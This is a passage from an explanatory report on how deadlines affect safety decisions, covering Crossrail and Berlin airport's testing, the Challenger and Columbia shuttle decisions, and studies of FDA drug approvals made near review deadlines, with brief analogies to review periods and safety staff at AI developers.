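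The fixed date and the contract structure both added to the cost. The project had 36 main contracts, and Crossrail Ltd had to compensate contractors whenever a delay on one held up work on another. The auditors found that the date drove much of the company's decision-making, and that trying to keep to it compressed the schedule and raised the risks. Passengers never used an undertested railway, because the opening was postponed rather than the testing cut short. The harm from the deadline was mostly financial, though the sponsors and the public also had poor information for several years.

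### Berlin Brandenburg's smoke extraction system

Berlin's new airport missed an opening date in October 2011, and its management set a new one of 3 June 2012. Airlines were to move overnight from the old airport, Tegel, which would then close. Thousands of volunteers acted as passengers in trial runs early in 2012, while the terminal was still a building site.

The terminal's fire protection was supposed to work automatically. When detectors located a fire, a control system had to start the sprinklers, open some doors and close others, run the extraction fans, and set flaps in the ducts to remove smoke and let in fresh air. The correct settings depended on where the fire was, and a wrong one could feed air to the fire or push smoke towards people trying to leave.

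The terminal's design made this harder. Hot smoke rises, and many large halls release it through openings in the roof. The planners wanted to keep the roof clear for appearance, so they routed smoke from the main hall down through ducts beneath it, which required powerful fans and a carefully balanced air supply. Several companies supplied different parts of the system, and the owners changed the terminal's layout during construction, which meant changing ducts, cables and software.

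Inspectors at Berlin airport could check each fan or door by itself, but acceptance also required the whole system to respond correctly to an alarm in any part of the building, a test comparable to the integrated test of a data centre. In spring 2012 the system did not respond correctly. Parts of it were unfinished, and inspectors found faults in the wiring and programming.

The airport company proposed opening on time anyway, with staff doing some of the automatic system's work. About 700 people, according to press reports, would watch for fires and operate doors by hand. This was a poor substitute, because a guard can raise an alarm or open a door but cannot coordinate fans and flaps across a large terminal in the first minutes of a fire.

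The building authority of Dahme-Spreewald, the rural district where the airport stands, had to approve the arrangement. It refused, and on 8 May the company cancelled the opening. Management then postponed the opening to March 2013 and again to October 2013, before it stopped naming a date.

Repairs took years. Engineers had to redo much of the cabling and divide the largest part of the smoke extraction system into smaller units that were easier to control. In 2019, inspectors tested whether the safety systems worked together, and the building authority approved the terminal in April 2020. Volunteers returned for a new round of trials only after that approval, this time in a finished building. The airport opened on 31 October 2020.

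The faults at Berlin airport were in its design and construction and took eight years to fix, so more time for testing in 2012 would not have saved the opening. The effect of the deadline is clearer in management's proposal, a few weeks before the planned opening, to change what counted as a working safety system when the existing one did not work.

### A reviewer who can warn and an authority that can refuse

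Crossrail's sponsors had more expert advice about their schedule than a rural building authority could have provided. But Jacobs could only warn, not intervene, as the Department for Transport noted in a 2024 review. Some people interviewed for the review thought Jacobs should have pressed its warnings harder, while the Assembly blamed the sponsors for not acting on them. Either way, the warnings could have an effect only if someone committed to opening in December 2018 chose to act on them.

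The Berlin terminal could not open without the authority's approval, so the authority could block the opening without persuading the airport's management to give up the date. Crossrail also needed regulatory approval before carrying passengers, but the company abandoned its date before reaching that point.

An authority that judges a finished building can prevent a dangerous opening, but it may do little to stop a project from working towards an impossible date for years. Berlin's passengers were protected, but its airlines and shopkeepers learned of the cancellation less than four weeks before the planned opening. The Department for Transport's 2019 review recommends setting the criteria for starting final tests well in advance, possibly years ahead, and making them hard to change. It also puts the burden on the project to prove that it is ready.

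### Announcing a range of dates

The same review, written jointly with the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, recommends that governments stop announcing a single opening date early in a project. They should treat any early date as provisional until planners have built a detailed schedule, compared it with similar projects and added a reserve. They should then publish a range based on three dates:

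- the earliest date the project could achieve
- the most likely date
- a backstop that it is very likely to meet

Progress reports would give the percentage chance of meeting each date in a range, and the range would narrow as uncertainty fell. If construction ran late, the project would reconsider the opening date instead of shortening the tests. The review warns against treating the test period as spare time in the schedule.

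The main objection to a soft date is that it weakens discipline. On this view, large projects slip anyway and builders pad their estimates, so a demanding target is the best way to speed up work. The earlier evidence on students and software teams gives this some support. The 2024 review of Crossrail also credits the company's "can do" culture with increasing the pace of work, but found that the same culture discouraged junior staff and contractors from raising problems.

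In Crossrail's last year, however, pressure to meet the opening date achieved little. The forecast cost of Paddington station rose by 21% between March and December 2018, from £473 million to £571 million. Part of the increase came from the later decision to delay the opening, and part paid for an attempt to speed up the work. The National Audit Office found that this attempt had little effect on productivity. A fixed date may well have helped earlier in the project, when contractors still had time to respond to it.

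The auditors accepted that pressing contractors to meet deadlines was useful, but criticised Crossrail Ltd for having no realistic plan alongside its ambitious one. A project could give contractors demanding targets and base its public range of opening dates on the realistic plan. Contractors would also see that range, and some would plan to finish by the latest date. Paying them for reaching earlier milestones would reduce that temptation, but would also give them a reason to declare unfinished work complete.

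Crossrail tried announcing date ranges, with mixed results. In March 2019 its new chair promised an opening window that would narrow as evidence came in, and the following month the company announced an opening between October 2020 and March 2021. The line opened nearly 14 months after that range ended, partly because of the covid-19 pandemic. It did open within a later range, January to June 2022, and TfL named the exact day only about three weeks ahead.

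Both ranges were six months wide, although the company knew far less in 2019 than it did later. It had only just produced a detailed plan, and its main programme of dynamic testing had been running for three months. A range with a reliable latest date would have had to be much wider, and harder to defend in public just after the company had missed its first date.

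## Challenger and Columbia: launch schedules and safety objections

Crossrail's deadline mostly cost money because nobody rode the railway before it was ready, but NASA flew crews on the space shuttle while engineers were still studying known faults. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed seven people.

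The shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter for the crew, an external fuel tank, and two solid rocket boosters. A leaking booster joint destroyed Challenger, and a piece of foam from the tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing. NASA had seen both kinds of fault in 1981, the shuttle's first year of flight.

### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promised routine and economical spaceflight, and more flights a year meant a lower cost per flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported that one early plan called for a mission a week. In 1985 NASA's goal was to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine that year and scheduled 15 for 1986.

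Even nine flights a year strained the system. The two crew simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. For Challenger's last flight, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters. After the accident, NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* put the maximum at 14 flights a year, even with a replacement orbiter and better facilities.

The pace also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found new seal damage in that mission's boosters, too late for the review.

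### Rubber seals in the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each main joint against hot gas. Pressure at ignition bent the joint and widened the gap that the rings had to fill within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills the gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

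The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found that when gas burned a ring on the second flight, NASA and Thiokol kept the design, and that they increased the amount of damage they would accept as it recurred. In December 1982 NASA concluded that the second ring was not a reliable backup, so a single failure could destroy the vehicle. It waived its own requirement for a backup in March 1983, about a week before the next flight. Two officials linked the waiver to that flight, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

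In July 1985 the joint damage led to a formal launch constraint, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. Senior shuttle managers told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

The flight records linked low temperatures to seal damage. Hot gas had reached the seals of the main joints on all four flights launched with joints colder than 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%.

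The damage was still more common on cold flights after NASA changed a leak test that was another possible cause. The test could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings, and NASA had raised its pressure in 1984. Among the 15 flights after that change, the damage affected all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones.

The link between temperature and O-ring damage is hard to see without the undamaged flights. The seven flights with damage ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious trend. On the night before the Challenger launch, the debate focused largely on two of them, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which seemed to suggest that temperature did not matter. The Rogers Commission later plotted the data with and without the undamaged flights.

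### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the decision from testimony. All times are Eastern.

1. **12:36 pm.** Managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning.
2. **2:30 pm.** Thiokol engineers in Utah met after hearing that the night would be exceptionally cold.
3. **5:45 pm.** In a first call, Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. One Marshall manager heard this as a recommendation to delay, while another heard only questions that needed investigating.
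4. **8:45 pm.** In a second call, the engineers presented their data. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous flight.
5. **Before 10:30 pm.** Mulloy disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.
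6. **10:30 pm.** Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision.
7. **11:00 pm.** Thiokol returned to the call, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked for objections, and nobody on the line spoke up.
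8. **Around midnight.** Mulloy and his superior called the shuttle programme manager about the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings.

Challenger launched late the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

### Who had to prove what

In a normal readiness review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was safe to fly, but Boisjoly testified that the engineers that evening had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Lund described the same reversal, which he said he had recognised only several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the Rogers Commission.

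Nobody could have proved before the launch whether Challenger's seals would hold at 31°F. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a seal failure, which put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 12% per flight. None of those flights had been colder than 53°F, so they were even weaker evidence about a launch at 31°F. With so little data, the decision depended on whether the launch had to be proven safe or unsafe. The normal rule required proof that it was safe, so inconclusive evidence would have meant waiting.

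Hardy's statement gave Thiokol a veto in practice, much like the building authority's power over Berlin's airport. But unlike the building authority, Thiokol depended on NASA, the organisation it could block, for business. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that the criticism had affected him much, and Mulloy said that Thiokol itself had asked for the private discussion.

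The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on poor communication, because the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) disagreed. It found that information about the joints had reached every level of management, and that the underlying problem was years of bad technical decisions. It also concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and that Congress had helped create the pressure. The Rogers Commission had found no outside pressure on the launch decision itself. Both findings can be true, since managers who have worked to an ambitious schedule for years can feel pressure to launch without anyone outside NASA intervening.

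### A date to restore NASA's credibility

In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how meeting a launch date of 19 February 2004 became the test of this. A shuttle was due to carry up Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the American part of the station.

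The date was realistic when NASA approved it, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary. By late summer 2002, they needed ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. Employees found the screensaver funny because they did not think anyone could meet the date.

Every month, the managers of the shuttle and station programmes told NASA's administrator how many days of schedule reserve remained. This typically took up more than half of their slides. As the reserve shrank, they regained days by reducing structural inspections, cutting some tests and doing more tasks in parallel. They also planned to work through holidays and add a third shift. Schedule-reserve charts show the days gained by dropping a test, but not the added risk.

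By December 2002, the schedule had no reserve left. A summary slide showed a most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April 2004 and an unchanged target of 19 February.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

Insulating foam kept ice from forming on the shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the orbiter, but pieces of foam came off on most flights. Some of the largest came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the tank joined the orbiter's nose.

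NASA normally classified such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, a problem that engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Over two decades the classification came to mean less:

| Date | Event | NASA's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1981 | Debris damages Columbia on the first flight | Replaces more than 300 tiles; engineers say they would have hesitated to clear the flight had they known |
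| June 1983 | First known loss from the bipod ramp | Closes the anomaly after repairing the orbiter, without correcting the cause |
| June 1992 | A piece measuring about 26 by 10 inches breaks off | One office calls it an "accepted risk", another says it is not a safety issue |
| 1993 | Two more flights lose foam from the tank | Closes the anomalies partly because the damage is within past experience |
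| October 2002 | Bipod foam hits a booster | Asks for a study, due after the next launch, and declares no anomaly |

The photographic team recommended declaring an anomaly in October 2002. Managers instead set a deadline of 5 December for the study, although the next flight was due on 10 November, and later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. A long delay to the November flight would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond the agreed 180 days and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet.

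NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam would not come off again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected this calculation, which left out known foam losses. It put the rate at about 10% of flights, based on seven foam losses in 72 flights with adequate images. At that rate, the chance of at least one more foam loss in the next two flights was 19%.

Foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers declined. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the images they needed to assess it. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, wrote in an email that the argument for flying after a foam strike the previous October had been "lousy". Most of her questions about the foam concerned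 the next launch.

### What the Columbia inquiry concluded about the schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was confident that there had been schedule pressure at NASA, but cautious about its effect. Senior managers denied any undue pressure, but their staff described a great deal of it, and the board sided with the staff. It found that NASA had accepted more and more risk to keep to a schedule it probably could not meet.

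The board wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" managers in the October foam decision and the response to Columbia's damage. Its *Executive Summary* lists schedule pressure as one of several organisational causes, along with tight resources and NASA's culture. The board did not conclude that the date alone caused the accident, or that anyone knowingly risked the crew to meet it. Nor did it show that NASA would have fixed the foam with more time. Columbia's last flight was a science mission that did not visit the station, and NASA had repeatedly postponed it in favour of other flights.

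### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation of Challenger in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, managers did not knowingly break safety rules to meet a date. Engineers saw unexpected damage, studied it and found a reason to accept it, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return supported the next decision to accept damage, until the people involved no longer saw it as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

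Vaughan's theory also includes production pressure, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, lists among the features of the culture she described. In her account, years of pressure change what people see as a risk, whereas the simpler account is that a deadline makes them take risks they recognise.

Two episodes support Vaughan's account. On the day of the teleconference, NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of wind, which shows that managers would move a date for a reason they accepted. In the summer of 2002, when the Node 2 date was already under threat, NASA grounded the whole fleet over technical problems found on another orbiter, using up much of its schedule reserve. Yet the same managers kept flying despite foam losses, which they did not treat as a reason to stop. The chronology also supports Vaughan, since NASA was calling foam loss an accepted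 risk nine years before it chose the Node 2 date.

The schedule, unlike normalisation, could explain why managers in October 2002 treated a large loss of bipod foam more leniently than any known earlier one. It also helps explain Mulloy's reaction in 1986. A delay until the afternoon would have mattered little, but he was defending the flight rate more than that morning's launch, and he objected that a 53°F limit might prevent a launch until April.

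Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, combined the two explanations. He wrote that when engineering cannot keep up with the launch schedule, people alter the safety criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that they can certify flights in time. His account fits the record better than either explanation alone. The schedule caused most of its harm by affecting how NASA classified a hazard, and later managers relied on that classification.

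The Columbia report endorses Vaughan's idea, but this is not independent confirmation, because Vaughan largely wrote one of its chapters.

### An engineering authority outside the schedule

If deadlines distort how hazards are classified, someone who is not responsible for the deadline should classify them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Safety staff at AI developers may also depend on people responsible for release deadlines.

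NASA set up such an authority in 2005 and reorganised it the following year. Senior engineers and safety officials outside the programmes' chain of command could challenge a programme's decision and appeal as far as the administrator, who made the final decision.

The arrangement was soon tested under a deadline, because NASA now had to finish the station by 2010, when the shuttle was due to retire. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, a 2006 news report, describes the agency delivering a redesigned tank to the launch site before completing the tank's safety tests. At the readiness review that June, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because waiting would have left less time for the remaining flights before 2010.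 The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter on the station if foam damaged the orbiter. The shuttle returned safely.

The authority had no veto, but it brought the disagreement to the person making the decision, which had not happened in 1986. The shuttle then completed its remaining flights without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of none in the 22 flights after Columbia was about 68%. Node 2 reached orbit in October 2007, more than three and a half years after the date on the screensaver, and the station programme continued despite the delay.

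In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, after several of its thrusters had failed on the way there. Boeing considered the capsule safe. NASA could not predict the thrusters' behaviour with enough confidence, and this time it treated that uncertainty as a reason not to put the crew on board. It brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts waited months for another spacecraft.

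NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was much more critical of the mission as a whole. It classified the flight in the agency's most serious category of mishap and found failures of leadership and culture as well as hardware. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The Columbia board had tried to protect its technical authority from budget and schedule pressure, but this pressure came from a programme goal.

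## Drug approvals: measured effects of review deadlines

Two shuttle accidents are too few to measure how much a schedule adds to the risk of disaster. Drug approvals are easier to study because a regulator makes dozens of similar decisions a year, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems with the drugs afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs against deadlines since the early 1990s. Several research teams have compared the drugs it approved just before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

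A company normally finishes its main clinical trials before it applies for approval, so the deadline mainly limits how long reviewers can spend on the evidence. An application can exceed 100,000 pages, and reviewers have to decide the doses, the approved uses and the warnings as well as whether to approve the drug. A hurried review could therefore make a drug more dangerous even if reviewers with more time would also have approved it.

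### Fees in exchange for a clock

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs it would eventually approve. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire staff, and the FDA would review applications within set times. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, one that promises a significant improvement over existing treatments. The standard limit fell to 10 months after Congress renewed the programme in 1997.

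The FDA promised to decide on 90% of drug applications by their deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law requires it to do so. But the fees it collects from drug companies lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, so the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it kept missing its targets.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) notes that a late review no longer counts towards the FDA's annual target, so the agency has much less reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. A review that is one day late affects the target as much as one that is six months late. Review periods proposed for AI models could create the same incentive.

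Because the deadline requires only a decision, reviewers can also meet it by declining to approve the drug, which often just sends the application back to the company for more work. That option puts the FDA in a better position than a builder who must finish in time for an opening ceremony.

### Approvals bunch before the date

Carpenter and colleagues studied whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. They used data on 1,034 new molecular entities approved from 1950 to 2008, which are drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before. For each month of a review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug that month if it has not already done so.

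Under the six-month deadline, priority drugs still awaiting a decision were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. Reviews from before the act showed no peak in the sixth month.

Standard drugs provide a better test, because their deadline moved. These are the estimated hazards relative to a common baseline:

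| Month of review | Under the 12-month clock | Under the 10-month clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. The drugs themselves are unlikely to explain this shift. The fall in approvals after the 10-month deadline was too small to distinguish from chance, but overall there is strong evidence that the deadline changed when drugs were approved.

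### Safety problems after approval

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first study of what later happened to drugs approved shortly before the deadline, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. They reported the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

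Compared with other drugs, those approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form, such as a particular tablet strength. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

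Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the findings in a letter to the journal a few months later. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by its conclusion. Its fuller analysis in 2012 covered a longer period, with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007:

| Later event | Odds ratio, 2008 | Odds ratio, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
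| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 (not significant) |

If 5% of other drugs received a new black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 15% of drugs approved just before the deadline did. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval is roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for this ratio and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawal ratio. The 2012 study therefore supports a higher risk of both outcomes, but its estimates of how much higher are imprecise. Drugs approved just before the deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts.

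Discontinued dosage forms were always the weakest of these measures, since a manufacturer may drop a tablet simply because it sells badly.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm arises at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector general, FDA staff described a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that advisory committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines were introduced. Among drugs with a deadline, those approved just before it seemed less likely to have had a committee review, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

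### Harder drugs or hurried reviews

All of these comparisons are limited because the drugs approved just before a deadline are not a random sample. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review and is also more likely to cause safety problems after approval.

Suppose 5% of simple applications and 20% of difficult ones lead to a later warning, however long the review takes. If reviewers finish all the simple applications early and need until the deadline for the difficult ones, the odds ratio for warnings is 4.75. This is higher than the ratio Carpenter's team found in either study, even though the deadline causes no harm in this example.

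The opposite bias is also possible. Reviewers with serious doubts about a drug may let the deadline pass or refuse approval, which would make the drugs approved just before the deadline look safer than the rest.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adjusting for the disease, priority status, year, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. They also matched drugs approved just before the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. These methods account for measured differences, but not for a reviewer's private doubts about, for example, a drug's effect on the liver, because those doubts are not in the data.

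Another check compared drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the act, when there was no deadline. The results agreed with the main finding. If long reviews simply indicate difficult drugs, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so this check addresses that problem better. It is still imperfect, because the deadline changed when drugs were approved. A drug that once needed 18 months may have been approved in month 12 under the new rules, so the group approved under the deadline probably contains more of the hardest cases.

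The change in the review deadline from 12 to 10 months could have provided a stronger test of whether hurried reviews cause safety problems. If they do, the problems should have moved to month 10 along with the approvals. Carpenter and colleagues used the change to study the timing of approvals, but their main safety analysis combined both periods, probably because withdrawals are too rare to analyse each period separately.

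The results of later studies conflict. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 32% had a safety event after approval. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the deadline (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). But they were less than half as frequent among products reviewed in under 200 days, so a fast review is evidently not dangerous in itself. The most likely reason is that reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear. The same selection effect makes approvals near the deadline hard to interpret.

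How close a drug's approval came to the FDA's review deadline did not predict whether it later received a boxed warning or was withdrawn for safety reasons, according to *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017), a news report on a study by FDA officials. The study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), covered 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning, which fits the idea that the kind of drug matters more than the timing. The officials concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they have at the time.

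Their study drew on the FDA's internal records but had few events to analyse. Of the 219 drugs, 11 were withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings. If half the drugs had been approved near the deadline and the deadline made no difference, that half would still account for eight or more of the 11 withdrawals about 11% of the time by chance. An eight-to-three split corresponds to an odds ratio of almost three. The study therefore had little chance of detecting even a large effect on withdrawals, though it had a better chance of detecting one on warnings.

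Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. They took this as evidence against the claim that faster approval had compromised safety. The finding is useful for judging the act as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the deadlines. The act also paid for extra staff, who may have improved some reviews while the deadlines harmed others, leaving the average unchanged.

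The link between approvals near the deadline and later safety problems has appeared in more than one dataset. Haste is a plausible cause of part of it, but because the selection problem remains unsolved, none of the studies can establish how large that part is.

### December, month ends and holidays

One way around the selection problem is to study calendar dates, which are unrelated to how long a review has taken. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) does this with 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016, and 4,871 approvals up to 2014 from the UK, Japan, China, South Korea, the European Union and several EU members.

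December had 15% of the year's drug approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Regulators approved about 50% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in its other ten-day periods. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in Europe or the United States.

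Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because regulators try to finish pending work before a natural break, although nobody requires them to. Formal deadlines cannot explain it, because review periods differ in length between regulators and start whenever a company applies. Annual reporting cannot explain it in the United States either, because the FDA counts its approvals by a fiscal year that ends in September. Outside the United States, the approval date is the first date on which a commercial database listed the drug as registered or launched, so record-keeping may account for some of the December surge there.

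Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, though the US estimate was only marginally significant in this strict comparison. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the increase was about 24% in the United States and 8% in the EU. The US results held after the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used, which matters because drugs taken by more people produce more reports.

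The researchers then tested whether weaker drugs simply happened to arrive in December:

- **Type of drug.** December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or their biological target, and the US results held after adjusting for disease and priority status.
- **Time under review.** December approvals had not spent unusually long under consideration, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year.
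- **Timing by companies.** A company hoping for a lax December review would submit a standard drug in February or a priority drug in June. US applications showed no surge in those months.
- **Workload.** December drugs had more adverse effects in years when December's share of approvals was higher. In the United States, a rise of nine percentage points in that share went with about 10% more reports per drug.

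Cohen and colleagues also checked US drugs that were due for a decision in December, regardless of when they were approved. These drugs had no more adverse effects than others, and possibly slightly fewer, which the researchers read as further evidence that companies do not time risky applications for December.

But the result also counts slightly against the paper's explanation that the December rush does harm. Drugs due in December should be approved in December more often than other drugs, so they should show some of that harm. The effect might be too small to see. If being due in December raised the chance of a December approval by 30 percentage points, a 20% increase in adverse effects among drugs approved in December would appear as an increase of only about 6% among drugs due in December. Still, the test doesn't rule out that the risky December drugs are mostly ones delayed until then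 by a difficult review.

The calendar study deals with the selection problem better than the deadline studies do, because a drug does not become harder to review when a holiday approaches. But a regulator faces no penalty for letting a review run past the end of the year, so the study suggests that haste can harm reviews without showing how much a formal deadline contributes.

Cohen and colleagues also considered why hurried regulators would approve drugs instead of rejecting them. Approvals are visible at once, and politicians and journalists count them as output. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, whereas a rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and sometimes from patients.

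Their rough estimate of the harm starts with 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU, and 1,200 adverse-effect reports for a typical drug. An increase of 20% adds about 18,500 reports a year. Deaths make up 7.6% of US reports, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. These figures hold only if hurry caused the whole increase. A report also records only a suspicion that the drug caused the death.

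The researchers suggest two remedies. Regulators could cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or they could put drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding-tank" and look at them again in early January. The cap might simply delay good drugs. The second look targets the suspected problem more directly, but would add a few weeks' delay and take some staff time.

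### What patients gained from faster review

Any delay also does harm, because patients may die waiting for a drug that works. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the user-fee acts, mostly in the first five years.

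Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the value of this speed. They used drug sales to calculate the economic benefit of earlier access, then converted it to the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the acts caused every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted under the first two of them, and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even then, the loss was about 56,000 years of life, and the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times that.

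The benefit is an economic value expressed in years of life, not a count of patients who survived. The estimate of harm is deliberately high for withdrawn drugs, but it omits injuries from drugs that stayed on sale, including any that a more careful label would have prevented. Still, the gap between the two figures is so large that the acts probably did more good than harm.

The figures from Philipson and colleagues don't settle whether the deadlines were a good idea, because they measure the combined effect of the deadlines and the extra funding in the acts. That funding helped pay for more reviewers, and more staff can shorten a review without making it less thorough. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and some of that growth came from the fees. The same funding with more flexible deadlines might have kept most of the benefit.

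Some people who had wanted faster approval came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who looked back on the campaign and said, "We have arrived in hell." The activist complained that toxic drugs had reached patients without rigorous evidence that they worked. This criticism applies to the standard of proof as much as to the deadline.

### A later start and more meetings

The FDA redesigned the clock for reviews of novel drugs that began from October 2012. FDA's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2017) describes the main changes:

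- The clock starts at the 60-day filing date, about two months after the company submits its application. A standard review therefore takes about 12 months from submission, and a priority review about eight.
- The FDA updates the company midway through the review on the problems it has found.
- Both sides meet again late in the review, while there is still time to deal with what remains.

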